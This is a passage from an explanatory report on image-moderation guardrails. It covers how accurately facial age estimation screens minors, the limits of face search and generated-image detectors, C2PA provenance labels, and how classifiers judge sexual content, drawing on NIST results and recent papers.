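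The same MAE can produce very different error rates, depending on the challenge age. Suppose that an algorithm's errors follow a bell curve centred on the true age, with an MAE of 2.5 years. The standard deviation is then the MAE multiplied by √(π/2), or about 3.1 years. If the challenge age is 18, a 17-year-old passes when the software overestimates their age by at least one year, which happens 37% of the time. If the challenge age is 25, the overestimate has to be at least eight years, which happens 0.5% of the time.

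Large errors are more common in practice than the bell curve predicts. Cognitec's algorithm had an MAE of 2.5 years on immigration-office portraits of people aged 18 to 24. It estimated 2.7% of 17-year-olds to be 25 or older, about five times what a bell curve with that MAE predicts. The gap was wider at a challenge age of 28, where the measured rate was 0.6%, nearly thirty times the predicted 0.02%.

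Bias may explain part of the gap. If the algorithm overestimated the ages of 17-year-olds by about two years on average, with the same spread, it would pass roughly 2.7% of them at a threshold of 25. But its MAE for 17-year-olds would then be about 3 years, and it would pass only 0.2% of them at a threshold of 28, a third of the measured rate.

Long tails are probably part of the explanation too. A distribution has long tails if very large errors are more common than a bell curve allows. There are signs of this in NIST's figures for Cognitec's algorithm on people aged 18 to 24. If the errors followed a bell curve centered on zero with an MAE of 2.5 years, half of them would be smaller than 2.1 years, and their sizes would have a standard deviation of 1.9 years. NIST measured a median of 2.0 years and a standard deviation of 2.2 years. The typical error is therefore slightly smaller than the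 bell curve predicts, while the large errors are larger or more common. This pattern could come from a mixture of people whom the software misjudges in different ways, or from a few badly misread photographs. A uniform bias can't produce it, because shifting a bell curve while keeping its MAE the same makes the sizes of the errors vary less.

The comparison isn't exact because the samples differ. The MAE comes from young adults in whatever mix the immigration offices photographed, while the 2.7% comes from 17-year-olds in twelve equally weighted groups. Groups that are rare in the photographs, and for whom the software does badly, count for more in the 2.7%, which may explain some of the fivefold gap.

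Comparing algorithms with each other avoids that problem, because all were tested on the same photographs. An entry from the Czech Technical University in Prague had the same MAE as Cognitec's, 2.5 years, but passed 6.4% of 17-year-olds at a threshold of 25. Neurotechnology's first entry had a lower MAE than Yoti's 2023 prototype (3.7 years against 4.1) but passed more than three times as many 17-year-olds (35.3% against 11.0%). MAE can favor the worse algorithm for screening out minors because it weights underestimates and overestimates equally, although only overestimates let minors through.

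### The case for using it at the door

Age estimation can still be useful for controlling access. With a good algorithm and a challenge age of 25, about 98% of 17-year-olds and more than 99% of 15-year-olds have to provide further proof of age, while most adults over 30 can get access without showing a document. Websites have usually asked users to type in their date of birth instead, which doesn't stop anyone willing to lie. Rijo reports that in January 2025 Ofcom listed facial age estimation among the methods that can be highly effective, and ruled that self-declaration is not highly effective.

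Patrick Grother, who leads biometric testing at NIST, previewed the first results at an industry summit in 2024. He suggested that age estimation with effective thresholds is potentially as effective as checking the date of birth on an identity document, according to Biometric Update's *NIST finds biometric age estimation effective in first benchmark coming soon*. This is plausible because, although a printed date of birth is exact, a teenager can borrow an older sibling's card or buy a forged one, and a cashier who only reads the date will miss both.

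But the claim depends on a wide margin and a quick way for adults caught in it to prove their age. Both are harder to arrange where a rule sets the age limit at 13 or 16. A wrongly challenged 16-year-old may have no credit card or driving licence. Rijo also cites Ofcom's view that current methods tell adults from under-18s reasonably well, but that far fewer can tell a 14-year-old from a 16-year-old.

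NIST's figures also cover only one photograph per person, so they don't account for repeated attempts. If a check passed 10% of 17-year-olds at each attempt, and the attempts were independent, 41% would get through within five tries. But the software tends to misjudge the same face in the same direction, so retries would help some teenagers a lot and others hardly at all. Operators would still be wise to limit retries.

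### The accuracy limits reported for Meta

Until recently, operators mostly chose their own error rates, but a US legal settlement has now reportedly set some. On 26 August 2026 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, settled a child-safety case with 47 state attorneys general, the District of Columbia and three territories. It admitted no wrongdoing but agreed to change its products and pay up to about $17 billion, according to *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (Jackson, 2026).

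CaraComp, citing an August article in Biometric Update, reports that the settlement limits how often a commercial age-check tool that Meta relies on may pass a minor as an adult. The limit is 3% for ages 13 to 15 and 10% for ages 16 and 17. These numbers come from trade reporting, not the text of the settlement, and CaraComp leaves out important details, such as which photographs a tool must be tested on and how many of each age.

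The limits are achievable on NIST's portraits. With a challenge age of 25, 17 of the 33 algorithms in the August 2025 results passed no more than 3% at ages 14 and 15 and no more than 10% at 16 and 17. With a challenge age of 28, 30 of them met both limits. The rates at 13 should be lower still. A challenge age of 18 would leave no margin for error and would fail badly. Even if errors followed the bell curve with an MAE of 2.5 years, it would pass 37% of 17-year-olds, and reducing that to 10% would take a challenge age of about 21.

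The limits are also less strict than they may sound. A tool that only just met the 10% limit would classify 100,000 out of a million 16- and 17-year-olds as adults. The limit also applies to the two ages combined, so a tool could classify 6% of 16-year-olds and 14% of 17-year-olds as adults and still comply, if the test included equal numbers of each.

As reported, the limits apply only to minors who pass, not to how many adults a tool may challenge. A weak algorithm can therefore comply by raising its challenge age and sending more adults to a document check, which collects more sensitive data than estimating age from a face. *Meta's $18 billion settlement bets on AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports privacy groups' concern that data collected to establish someone's age can be "leaked, hacked, or misused". *Meta's $17 Billion Settlement is a Bad Deal for Teens* (Greene, 2026), written for the Electronic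 Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, calls the settlement bad for all internet users. Others welcomed it. Jackson quotes Holly Grosshans of Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children's use of media, listing "robust age assurance" among the protections her organisation had been fighting for.

This trade-off concerns account holders. CaraComp mentions no accuracy limit for software that estimates the age of a person in a picture someone else posted or generated.

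### Why portraits do not stand for moderated images

The immigration-office portraits behind most of these figures are close to ideal. According to NIST (2026), they have a plain, usually white background, generally conform to an international standard for face images, and show people who had taken off their glasses. Software tends to do worse on the border webcam pictures, where heads are turned and faces badly lit, although these travellers were still standing in front of an officer. In images that need moderation, a face may be small, half hidden, in shadow or seen from the side, and nobody can ask the person to look at the camera.

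In the NIST evaluation, Hanaoka and colleagues also chose not to measure the effects of disguises, cosmetics or attempts to trick the camera. Every picture in the four sets came from an official procedure, so the results include no error rate for AI-generated or edited faces.

The people in the images also differ. Immigration offices photograph whoever applies, and most applicants look roughly their age. The sexual images that a moderation system checks show many adults in their late teens and early twenties, and some whom producers chose or styled to look younger, like the women in Rosenbloom's experiment. An error rate measured on ordinary applicants probably understates the error rate on these images.

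Even with perfect portraits, the margin that makes age estimation useful at a door can make an image classifier flag most adults aged 18 to 20. With a challenge age of 25, Idemia's algorithm caught 98.1% of 17-year-olds, but it also challenged 97.0% of 18-year-olds, 94.3% of 19-year-olds and 89.8% of 20-year-olds. If a website that lawfully hosts adult pornography used it to check 1,000 images of 20-year-olds and one image of a 17-year-old, the software would almost certainly flag the 17-year-old, along with about 898 of the adults. Lowering the threshold to 18 would flag fewer adults, but the bell curve with an MAE of 2.5 years suggests that the software would then miss the 17-year-old more than a third of the time and still flag about a quarter of the 20-year-olds.

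## How software decides whether a pictured person is real

The rules for pictures of real people differ from those for pictures of invented people, so a guardrail often has to determine whether the person in a picture exists. That involves three separate questions: whether a camera or an image generator made the picture, whose face it shows, and whether that person agreed to the picture.

### Generated pictures of real people

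A generator can draw a living politician as easily as an invented one, so detecting that a picture is generated doesn't rule out that it shows a real person. Editing tools have made it harder to separate generated pictures from photographs of real people. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and colleagues, 2026) points out that editing tools that follow written instructions regenerate the whole picture even for a small local change. The result may contain none of the original pixels and still show the person in the original photograph.

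A picture shared with permission and a copy posted without it can be the same file, so a company has to look outside the image for evidence of consent. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) describes one approach. At launch, the video generator blocked videos of real people, except for users who had opted in through a feature called cameo. The company can then check consent using a record the user created, and the software only has to work out whether a real person is present and who it is.

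### How software compares two faces

To work out whose face a picture shows, software converts the face into a face embedding, a list of numbers that often has several hundred entries. Developers train a neural network on many photographs of each of many people, adjusting it until photographs of one person give similar lists and photographs of different people give dissimilar ones. The program can then compare two embeddings u and v, commonly by the cosine of the angle between them:

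similarity = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. Dividing by the bottom removes the effect of how large the numbers in each list are overall. Identical embeddings score 1, and unrelated faces usually score close to 0. Two photographs of one woman taken ten years apart might score 0.6, and photographs of two strangers 0.1. The operator picks a threshold in between, and the program declares a match above it. A higher threshold lowers the false match rate (FMR), which is the share of comparisons between two different people that the program declares a match. It also makes the program reject more pairs that show the same person.

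A face embedding helps identify whose face is in a picture but contains little about how the picture was made. In *Performance Decay in Deepfake Detection*, Richings, Leblanc and colleagues (2025) compared their own detector with FaceNet, a well-known face-recognition network. They note that FaceNet's embeddings don't capture features that occur only in deepfakes, because the network was trained only on real images. Embeddings are therefore useful for finding out whose likeness a generated picture shows, but a poor way to tell that it is generated.

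### Searching for someone who may not be there

When a user claims to be a particular person, software only has to compare two photographs. A moderation system usually starts with an unknown face, so it has to search a gallery, a stored set of known faces that may not include the person pictured. The search can miss someone who is in the gallery or return a name for someone who isn't. NIST (2019) calls the rates of these errors the false negative identification rate and the false positive identification rate.

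NIST also distinguishes between investigation and identification searches. An investigation search sets the threshold at zero, so the program returns its closest candidates however poor they are, and a person has to sort through them. In an identification search, the threshold is above zero and the program may return no candidates. A guardrail that blocks pictures automatically needs a threshold above zero, because otherwise every face would match someone.

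The chance of a false match grows with the gallery. If the person is absent, the program has to reject all N stored faces to get the right answer. Each rejection has a probability of 1 − FMR, so if the comparisons are independent:

chance of at least one false match = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N

With an FMR of one in a million, which sounds very safe, the results are:

| Faces in the gallery | Chance of at least one false match | Average number of false matches |
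|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.0% | 0.01 |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 63.2% | 1 |
| 10,000,000 | more than 99.99% | 10 |

A search of a large gallery therefore needs a far stricter threshold than a comparison of two faces. NIST's *The 2017 IARPA Face Recognition Prize Challenge (FRPC)* describes a contest in which algorithms had to find a face cropped from a video frame among 691,282 portraits, with a false positive in only 1 in 1,000 searches. By the formula, meeting that limit requires an FMR of about one in 690 million. A threshold that strict also rejects more true matches, especially when the picture is blurred or the face is turned away.

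### Where real searches depart from the formula

The formula assumes that every face is equally likely to produce a false match, but some faces have many more near neighbours than others. Suppose that the FMR averages one in a million, but that all the false matches come from a tenth of faces, each with an FMR of one in 100,000. In a gallery of a million people, a search for one of those faces almost always returns a false match, and a search for any other face never does. About 10% of all searches then return a false match, instead of the 63% that the formula gives.

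The FMR also depends on who is in the gallery. Developers often measure it on random pairs of people, many of whom differ in age or sex and are easy to tell apart. If the gallery consists of young actresses and the service mostly receives pictures of young women, the true rate will be higher than the measured one. NIST's *Annex 17* (2019) notes that scores tend to rise with gallery size because a larger gallery contains more similar people. False match rates also differ between demographic groups, and *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reports that these differences remained in September.

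Some programs also adjust the score for each stored face based on the rest of the gallery. In its test of iris recognition, NIST warns that these scores are "not truly one-to-one". An FMR measured on separate pairs of people therefore can't predict how such a search will behave. For all these reasons, an operator has to measure the false positive rate of the whole search on its own gallery and kind of pictures. The formula is still useful for making a first estimate and spotting impossible claims.

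### NIST's latest search results

NIST continuously tests searches of this kind. In August 2026 IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that its algorithm had come first in every category of mugshot search, including one against a gallery of 12 million people. It also reported over 40% fewer errors than its 2025 entry in searches of visa and border photographs. The vendor is reporting its own results, and a buyer can't tell from a 40% reduction how often errors still occur.

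Face recognition vendors are close in accuracy, and the gaps between them were narrowing in August (Singal, *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening*, 2026). A month later TrueSight Laboratories, a little-known American developer, ranked high on NIST's leaderboard (Singal, *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy's multidimensionality*, 2026). In October NIST began requiring new entrants to its 1:N evaluation to first meet a minimum standard in one-to-one comparisons (Singal, *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation*, 2026).

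ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reports that an algorithm from the Japanese company NEC missed 0.15% of the people it should have found, at a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000 searches. That is an excellent result for a border agency, but a service that checks a million faces a day, of which 100 belong to people in its gallery, would get about 100 correct matches and 1,000 false ones, so only 9% of its matches would be right.

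The figures would probably be worse for moderated images. Mugshots and visa photographs show one person facing the camera, but the pictures people post or generate often don't.

### Why software can list celebrities but not private people

A company can build a gallery of public figures fairly easily because there are few of them and the web has many photographs labeled with their names. With 10,000 faces in the gallery and a false match rate of one in a million, about 1% of searches for people outside the gallery would return a false match, which may be tolerable if the only consequence is a refused request. The company can also refuse requests that name a public figure. Sora 2 launched with a block on making videos of public figures from text prompts.

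Such a gallery does not include a classmate or a former partner. Google's Imagen filters reflect this, as they had a code for celebrities but none for recognisable private individuals. A gallery of everyone alive would hold about eight billion faces and, by the formula, would need an FMR of about one in 800 billion to keep false matches to 1% of searches. It would also need photographs of everyone, including people who have never used the service.

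The law makes even a smaller gallery hard to build. The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires private companies to give written notice and get a written release before collecting a scan of someone's face geometry, and lets people sue companies that don't. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation forbids companies to process biometric data to identify a person unless that person explicitly consents or another narrow exception applies. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that create or expand face-recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping pictures from the internet or security cameras.

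These laws have had practical effects. Facebook once held embeddings of its users' faces to suggest whom to tag in photographs. It paid $650 million to settle an Illinois lawsuit and announced in 2021 that it would delete the face templates of more than a billion people. Clearview AI, an American company that had scraped billions of photographs from the web, agreed in 2022 to stop selling access to its gallery to most private companies in the United States. The laws protect private people from surveillance, but they also prevent a generator from recognising a private person whose picture somebody wants to misuse.

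A generator can protect private people without recognising them if it treats every realistic person in an uploaded picture as real. OpenAI restricted uploads that showed a photorealistic person when it launched Sora 2. This approach also stops users from animating pictures of themselves or of realistic characters they have invented. Some companies therefore let consenting people enrol their own faces.

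### Lookalikes, and people nobody named

A match means that two faces are similar, but different people can have similar faces, as identical twins do. If a woman resembles a famous actress, a guardrail built to protect the actress may refuse to edit the woman's own photographs. It will probably refuse every time, because her face doesn't change between uploads. A higher similarity threshold would make these refusals less likely, but the guardrail would then miss more genuine pictures of the actress.

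The same difficulty arises with generated faces. A user may ask for "a nurse in her thirties" and get a face that looks like a real nurse in Leeds whom neither the user nor the company has heard of. This can happen by chance, or because the generator reproduces a face from its training data. If invented faces are about as likely as real ones to match a stranger, then at a false match rate of one in a million, an invented face would match roughly 8,000 of the eight billion people alive, and at one in a billion it would match about eight.

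Some resemblance to somebody is therefore unavoidable, so software couldn't enforce a rule that an image "must not look like a real person". A workable rule needs a particular person to compare the finished image with, such as someone named in the prompt, shown in an uploaded photograph, or listed in a gallery. Otherwise, the resemblance is usually discovered only if the person, or someone who knows them, sees the picture and complains.

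### What detectors of generated images learn

Software can't recognise most private people, so a company may instead check whether the picture is a photograph at all. Detectors of generated images look mainly for small statistical traces that generators leave. Many generators first produce a compact internal version of a picture and then enlarge it, which leaves regular patterns among neighbouring pixels that a camera wouldn't produce.

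Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AIGI-26*, describe a detector, MAFDNet, that shows how this works. It first applies fixed filters that remove most of the visible scene. One of them shrinks the picture x to half its size, enlarges it again and subtracts the result from the original:

r = x − Up(Down(x))

MAFDNet, a program that detects generated pictures, uses one filter to remove everything except the fine detail that resizing destroys. Other filters subtract the average of each pixel's neighbourhood or compare the red, green and blue values. A separate part uses a Fourier transform, which describes a picture as a sum of coarse and fine waves, to measure how strong the waves are in different size bands and directions. A neural network then learns which combinations are typical of generated pictures. In a test on pictures from recent generators, MAFDNet was right 88.5% of the time, compared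 with 80.9% using only the filters and 70.6% using only the wave measurements.

A detector that learns traces of this kind will probably be less accurate on pictures from a generator that leaves different ones. Miyachi and Uys (2026) report some evidence of this in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, where they tested a detector made by their own company, BitMind. They measure accuracy by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen generated picture higher than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. On one collection of 21 generators, the AUC was at least 0.999 for every generator that works by enlarging a compact internal version of the picture, but only 0.856 for one called Hourglass, which draws the pixels directly.

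Miyachi and Uys suggest that their detector relies partly on the traces of enlargement, but they note exceptions. For example, the detector easily caught images from Imagen 3, which comes from a family of generators that work directly on pixels. How well the training data covered each family may matter as much as how the generator works.

General-purpose vision-language models seem to rely more on what a picture shows than specialised detectors do. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) gives the example of a generated picture of the pope with a rainbow flag. Three specialised detectors classified it as a photograph, while three vision-language models classified it as generated, probably because the scene is unlikely. For a plausible scene with a figure meant to be former US president Joe Biden, the detectors classified the picture as generated and the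 vision-language models classified it as a photograph. An ordinary-looking portrait of an unknown person has few implausible details for a model to detect, and private people mostly appear in pictures like that.

### Deepfake-Eval-2024

Detectors have often scored almost perfectly on collections their developers chose and then failed on pictures from elsewhere. Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Deepfake-Eval-2024* with material that people had shared. They collected 1,975 images, along with video and audio, that users of social media or TrueMedia.org, a free checking service, had flagged in 2024 as possibly manipulated. They kept only images with photorealistic faces.

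A team of seven labelled the material by tracing original sources, consulting fact-checkers and looking for signs of AI generation. They left out anything they couldn't settle. The team leader relabelled a sample of 269 images and disagreed with the original label on 9% of them. These disagreements were all over whether there was enough evidence to decide, and no image was labelled "real" by one person and "fake" by the other.

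The table compares the results of three published detectors with their results on the data from their original publications. It also includes the best of eight commercial image detectors, whose names are confidential under the study's agreements with the vendors.

| Detector | AUC on original test data | AUC on Deepfake-Eval-2024 | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UFD | 0.94 | 0.56 | 99.9% | 63% |
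| DistilDIRE | 0.99 | 0.52 | 87% | 64% |
| NPR | 0.98 | 0.53 | 29% | 69% |
| Best commercial detector | – | 0.90 | 71% | 99% |

*(Recall and precision are for Deepfake-Eval-2024.)*

UFD had very high recall because it labeled nearly every image fake. Its precision of 63% is therefore close to the share of fakes in the collection, and a program that labeled every image fake would have done about as well. The commercial detector was much better. It was almost always right when it labeled an image fake, but it missed 29% of the fakes.

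The collection is harder to classify than ordinary traffic, because people tend to submit pictures they can't judge themselves. Those are also the pictures for which a service most needs an answer. Chandra and colleagues then retrained the published detectors on 60% of the material and tested them on the rest. NPR's AUC rose from 0.53 to 0.73, but DistilDIRE's rose only from 0.52 to 0.56, and UFD's stayed at 0.56. The researchers attribute the small gain partly to having few images for retraining.

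Miyachi and Uys later reported an AUC of 0.915 on the same images, which is statistically indistinguishable from the best commercial result. They also reported results at a strict threshold, which vendors rarely do. When the detector is set to wrongly flag no more than 1% of real photographs, it catches 58% of the fakes.

### Why detectors do worse on newer generators

Chrysidis and colleagues followed the decline over three years. They tested three specialised detectors and three vision-language models, without retraining them, on 10,866 images labelled as AI-generated in notes on the social network X and an equal number of real photographs that people had posted with misleading captions. Between early 2023 and late 2025, the recall of one specialised detector, RINE, fell from 75% to 39%, and that of the vision-language model Gemma 3 fell from 82% to 62%. The share of real photographs wrongly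 classified as AI-generated stayed roughly constant. An automatic procedure assigned the labels, and some are wrong: a manual check agreed with 91% of the AI-generated ones. But random labelling errors are unlikely to produce a steady decline in all six systems.

A detector can go out of date within months. Richings and colleagues trained one on deepfake videos from a collection first released in August 2024. It caught 99% of the fakes in that collection's test set but only 64% of those in the next version, which dates from April 2025 and uses other techniques. The AUC fell much less, from 0.997 to 0.902, so part of the loss came from a threshold that no longer suited the scores. The operator could recover some of it by choosing a new threshold, but would need labelled examples of the new fakes to do so.

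Ding and colleagues reported worse results in November 2026. Their collection has 126,600 pictures from 26 generators released or updated in 2025 and 2026, and as many real ones. Most of the 15 detectors they tested without retraining were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Three of them caught no more than 0.2% of the generated pictures because they called nearly everything real. After one of those three, AIDE, was retrained on 12,660 pictures from the collection, its accuracy rose from 49.7% to 87.1%, so the problem was evidently its old training data rather than its design.

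Retraining has limits too. MAFDNet achieved 88.5% accuracy on pictures from the 26 generators it had trained on, but 69.8% and 68.3% on two other recent collections. No other retrained detector did better on either.

Giakoumoglou and colleagues built a detector that had an average AUC of 0.974 on 14 generators it hadn't seen, far better than most earlier detectors managed on unfamiliar material. They blame poor performance on unfamiliar generators on the usual method of training, in which a detector memorises the fingerprints of particular generators. They started instead from DINOv3, a general vision network that had learned from images without captions, and adapted it only briefly, using a separate collection of images instead of the training set to decide when to stop. However, an operator can't work out from an AUC how many errors to expect at a given threshold.

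Frequent retraining may also help. BitMind runs a contest in which some participants generate pictures and others submit detectors, and it uses the results to update its product. Miyachi and Uys found that the product's AUC on a fixed test set rose from 0.842 for a version from November 2025 to 0.902 for one from April 2026. The April version also detected 92.3% of 16,068 pictures that participants generated more than two months later. Those pictures came from the same contest as the training data. They included no real photographs, so the result doesn't measure how often the product wrongly flags real ones.

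A generator's release date may not by itself make its pictures hard to detect. *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (2026) tested whether detectors' confidence scores become less reliable as generators get newer. It found that release date had no separate effect after accounting for how well the detector could tell that generator's pictures from real ones. The Hourglass result fits this, since the detector did far better on FLUX, which came out later. The study also found that, without labelled examples from the new generator, the scores were least reliable where the detector was worst at telling real from fake. A company therefore can't rely on low confidence scores to identify pictures that are unfamiliar to the detector.

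If a service has looser rules for invented people, a real person loses protection whenever the detector labels their photograph as generated. MAFDNet mislabeled about 10% of real pictures this way in its own test. In the tests on images from X, the rate ranged from 15% for GPT-5-mini to 31% for Gemma 3. At these rates, a "generated" label is a weak reason to treat someone as fictional, and even a correctly labeled image may show a real person's face.

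### What a provenance label proves

A service can look for a record of a picture's origin that came with the file, instead of inferring the origin from the pixels. The best-known standard for such records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. A camera or program that follows the standard attaches a list of statements to the file, such as which program made it and what edits followed. It adds a hash, a short code computed from the file's contents, and signs the whole record with a secret key. Other software checks the record by recomputing the hash and verifying the signature. The check fails if anyone has since altered the picture or the statements.

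A valid label proves that the holder of the key signed those statements about that file, but not that the statements are true, so its value depends on who signed it. A label in which OpenAI states that its own software made a picture is strong evidence that the picture is generated, because the company has no obvious reason to lie. A camera maker's label is good evidence that light reached a sensor at a certain time. Neither label names the person in the picture or shows that the person agreed to it.

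A missing label is weak evidence about whether a picture is generated. Most cameras and many generators have never attached labels, and websites often strip them from uploads. Suppose a service has 1,000 pictures, 200 of them generated, and that half of the generated pictures still carry a generator's label while no photographs do. Of the 900 pictures without a label, 100 are generated, so a missing label only lowers the chance that a picture is generated from 20% to 11%.

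For Sora 2, OpenAI planned to combine C2PA data on every file with a visible moving watermark on downloaded videos and an internal tool that helps determine whether its own products made a video. The tool can work even if the label is gone, but it covers only OpenAI's output, so a negative result cannot distinguish a video from another company's generator from one shot with a phone.

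## How software classifies sexual content

Judging whether a picture is sexual depends less on outside facts than judging age, identity or consent, because most of the evidence is in the picture. But people use "sexual" to mean at least three things, and software needs different evidence for each.

### Nudity, sexual activity and sexualisation

Software can detect nudity by looking for certain uncovered body parts, but it also has to recognise context, because rules often make exceptions. A service that bans nudity may still want to allow a photograph of a bare breast in a medical textbook or on a marble statue, so the software has to recognise the clinical setting or the stone.

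Sexual activity is an action, so the evidence for it is how people's bodies are positioned and what they are touching, even if a blanket hides nearly all of their skin.

Sexualisation means presenting a person mainly as an object of sexual interest. It can come from a pose, a camera angle, clothing, a gesture or added text. Swimwear at a beach shows why the amount of skin is a poor guide to it. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) measures exposure as the fraction of the visible person that is bare body skin:

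skin exposure = body skin / (body skin + face + clothes + hair)

A nudity classifier might give a swimmer in an ordinary holiday photograph a score of 0.7 and a fully dressed woman in a suggestive pose 0.05. The amount of bare skin is therefore an unreliable sign of whether an image sexualises someone.

*LlavaGuard* (Helff, Friedrich and colleagues, 2024) includes two training examples that illustrate the same point. An image of shirtless people playing chess in a pool is labeled "safe". An image of a couple in public, one with a hand on the other's buttocks, is labeled as violating the rule on sexual content, and the accompanying explanation mentions the gesture but not nudity.

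Written rules define sexual content differently. The social network Bluesky has separate labels for explicit pictures, suggestive pictures and non-sexual nudity, which *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail. Google's default rule in *ShieldGemma 2* (2025) covers only explicit or graphic sexual acts, and its examples include pornography and erotic nudity. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) uses an older OpenAI policy that covers all nudity and anything else meant to arouse. A suggestive picture of a clothed adult breaks the older OpenAI policy but not Google's rule, and Bluesky labels it "sexual".

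### Detectors of exposed body parts

NudeNet, a free program from 2019, detects individual body parts. *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026) describes how it works. The program resizes the picture, and a neural network marks regions in it, giving each a label, such as "exposed buttocks", and a confidence between 0 and 1. The program discards regions below 0.6, and the operator's rule turns the remaining labels into a decision.

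*SHIFT* (2026) counted a generated picture as inappropriate if NudeNet found any of nine exposed body parts, including feet, armpits and bellies, a rule that most beach photographs would fail. NudeNet also has separate classes for female and male breasts, so an operator can forbid one and allow the other.

Body-part detectors can flag images wrongly and can also miss nudity. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) uses a threshold of 0.8 for NudeNet because lower settings produce many wrongful flags. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (2025) manually checked a detector of this type on two sets of images chosen for clear nudity and found missed-detection rates of 21% and 25%. A nude picture often shows several of the parts a detector looks for, so a program may still flag it after missing one.

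This design lets a reviewer see which body part caused a flag. But a list of body parts has no entry for an act or a pose, so a detector can't recognise sexual activity under a blanket or a suggestive picture of someone who is dressed.

### Networks that score the whole image

Other programs score the picture as a whole instead of looking for individual body parts. Many use a vision transformer, a network that cuts the picture into small squares, converts each square into a list of numbers and repeatedly combines information from all of them. A final layer turns the result into a score. The network can learn to recognise poses and settings as well as bare skin, if its training labels reflect them.

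These networks can be small. Two of those compared in *KidsNanny* (2026) have about 85 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, whereas most of the policy-reading models described below have billions. Some give more than a yes or no. The Freepik model, which *Bias at the End of the Score* uses, sorts pictures into four levels from "neutral" to "high". Its developers trained it on 100,000 pictures labeled by software, so it may repeat that software's mistakes.

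A single score doesn't show why a picture is a problem. A score of 0.8 might come from a sexual act or from a nude statue, and an operator can't treat the two differently by moving the threshold.

The commercial classifier Hive, which Bluesky uses, gives each picture 128 scores, 59 of them about sexual content. Bluesky then applies fixed rules to the scores. For example, a score of at least 0.90 for sexual activity triggers the label "porn", while scores for sexual intent, sex toys or just underwear can trigger the label "sexual". Majumdar and colleagues call this brittle, because a picture that scores slightly under a threshold goes unlabelled even if the violation is obvious to a person.

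### Comparison with stored concepts

The image generator Stable Diffusion came out in 2022 with a filter that had no network of its own for recognising sexual images. It relied on CLIP, a general-purpose model whose developers had trained it on pictures and their captions so that a picture and a matching text get similar embeddings. According to Qu and colleagues, the filter worked like this:

1. CLIP converted the finished picture into an embedding v.
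2. The filter compared v with 20 stored embeddings c₁ to c₂₀, which came from words such as "nude", "sex" and "porn".
3. It blocked the picture if the similarity to any concept k was above that concept's own threshold: cos(v, cₖ) > tₖ.

Face-recognition software also uses the cosine to compare two faces. With this design, a developer can add a concept by typing a word and choosing a threshold, without collecting training pictures. But closeness to the word "nude" doesn't distinguish a life-drawing class from pornography, and the list has no way to specify exceptions.

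Q16, another program built on CLIP, learns its stored embeddings from examples. Its developers started with two sentences, roughly "This image is positive" and "This image is negative", and adjusted the sentences' embeddings to separate 2,941 labelled pictures as well as possible. Q16 covers violence and other disturbing content but not sexual content, so researchers often run it with NudeNet.

### Models that apply a written policy

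A vision-language model can take a written rule as input. LlavaGuard's default policy has nine categories, including separate ones for sexual content and nudity. Each category lists what an image "should not" contain and what it "can" contain. The nudity category forbids visible genitalia but allows educational content and artistic nudity that doesn't show them. LlavaGuard returns a rating, a category and a short explanation. An operator can change the rule by moving a line from one list to the other.

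Google's ShieldGemma 2 takes one policy at a time, followed by a question about whether the image violates it. The software then compares how likely the model is to answer "Yes" or "No":

score = (e^(LL(Yes)/T) + α) / (e^(LL(Yes)/T) + e^(LL(No)/T) + 2α)

LL is the logarithm of the probability the model gives to an answer, and T and α are settings. When T = 1, the exponentials equal the two probabilities. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.6, "No" has 0.3 and α is 0, the score is 0.6 / 0.9, or 0.67. Raising α to 0.1 lowers the score to 0.64, which is closer to one half. Because the score is a number, the operator can still choose a threshold.

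Meta's Llama Guard 4, also from 2025, gives a label instead of a score. Meta trained it on a fixed list of harms, and *Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026) classes it as not designed for changed policies.

Shieldstral, from the French company Mistral, is one of two models from July 2026 built to handle rules that change. It answers one yes-or-no question about an image or text. Its training paired the same content with questions that fit it and questions about some other harm. A violent picture should get "yes" to a question about violence and "no" to one about nudity, so the model can't do well just by detecting that the content is harmful.

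The other is PolicyShiftGuard, by Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyShiftGuard*. They trained it on pairs in which the image stays the same while one policy blocks it and the other allows it. Part of the loss is

L = max(0, m − [s(blocking policy) − s(allowing policy)])

where s is the model's score for "unsafe". The loss is zero only if the score under the blocking policy is higher by at least the margin m. If the model ignores the policy, the two scores are equal and the loss is m.

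### Scores on UnsafeBench

Qu and colleagues gathered 12,932 pictures by searching a web collection and a gallery of AI-generated ones for terms related to 11 categories of unsafe content, including hate and spam. They labelled the pictures themselves and discarded those they couldn't classify, such as blurry ones. That left 10,146, of which 40% were unsafe.

They report results as F1, which combines precision P and recall R into one number:

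F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

F1 is high only if both precision and recall are high. It also depends on how common violations are. In a test set where 40% of the pictures are violations, a program that flagged everything would get an F1 of 0.57.

The table gives F1 scores for the sexual category. All the classifiers date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

| Classifier | Design | All | Real | AI-generated |
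|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | Vision-language | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
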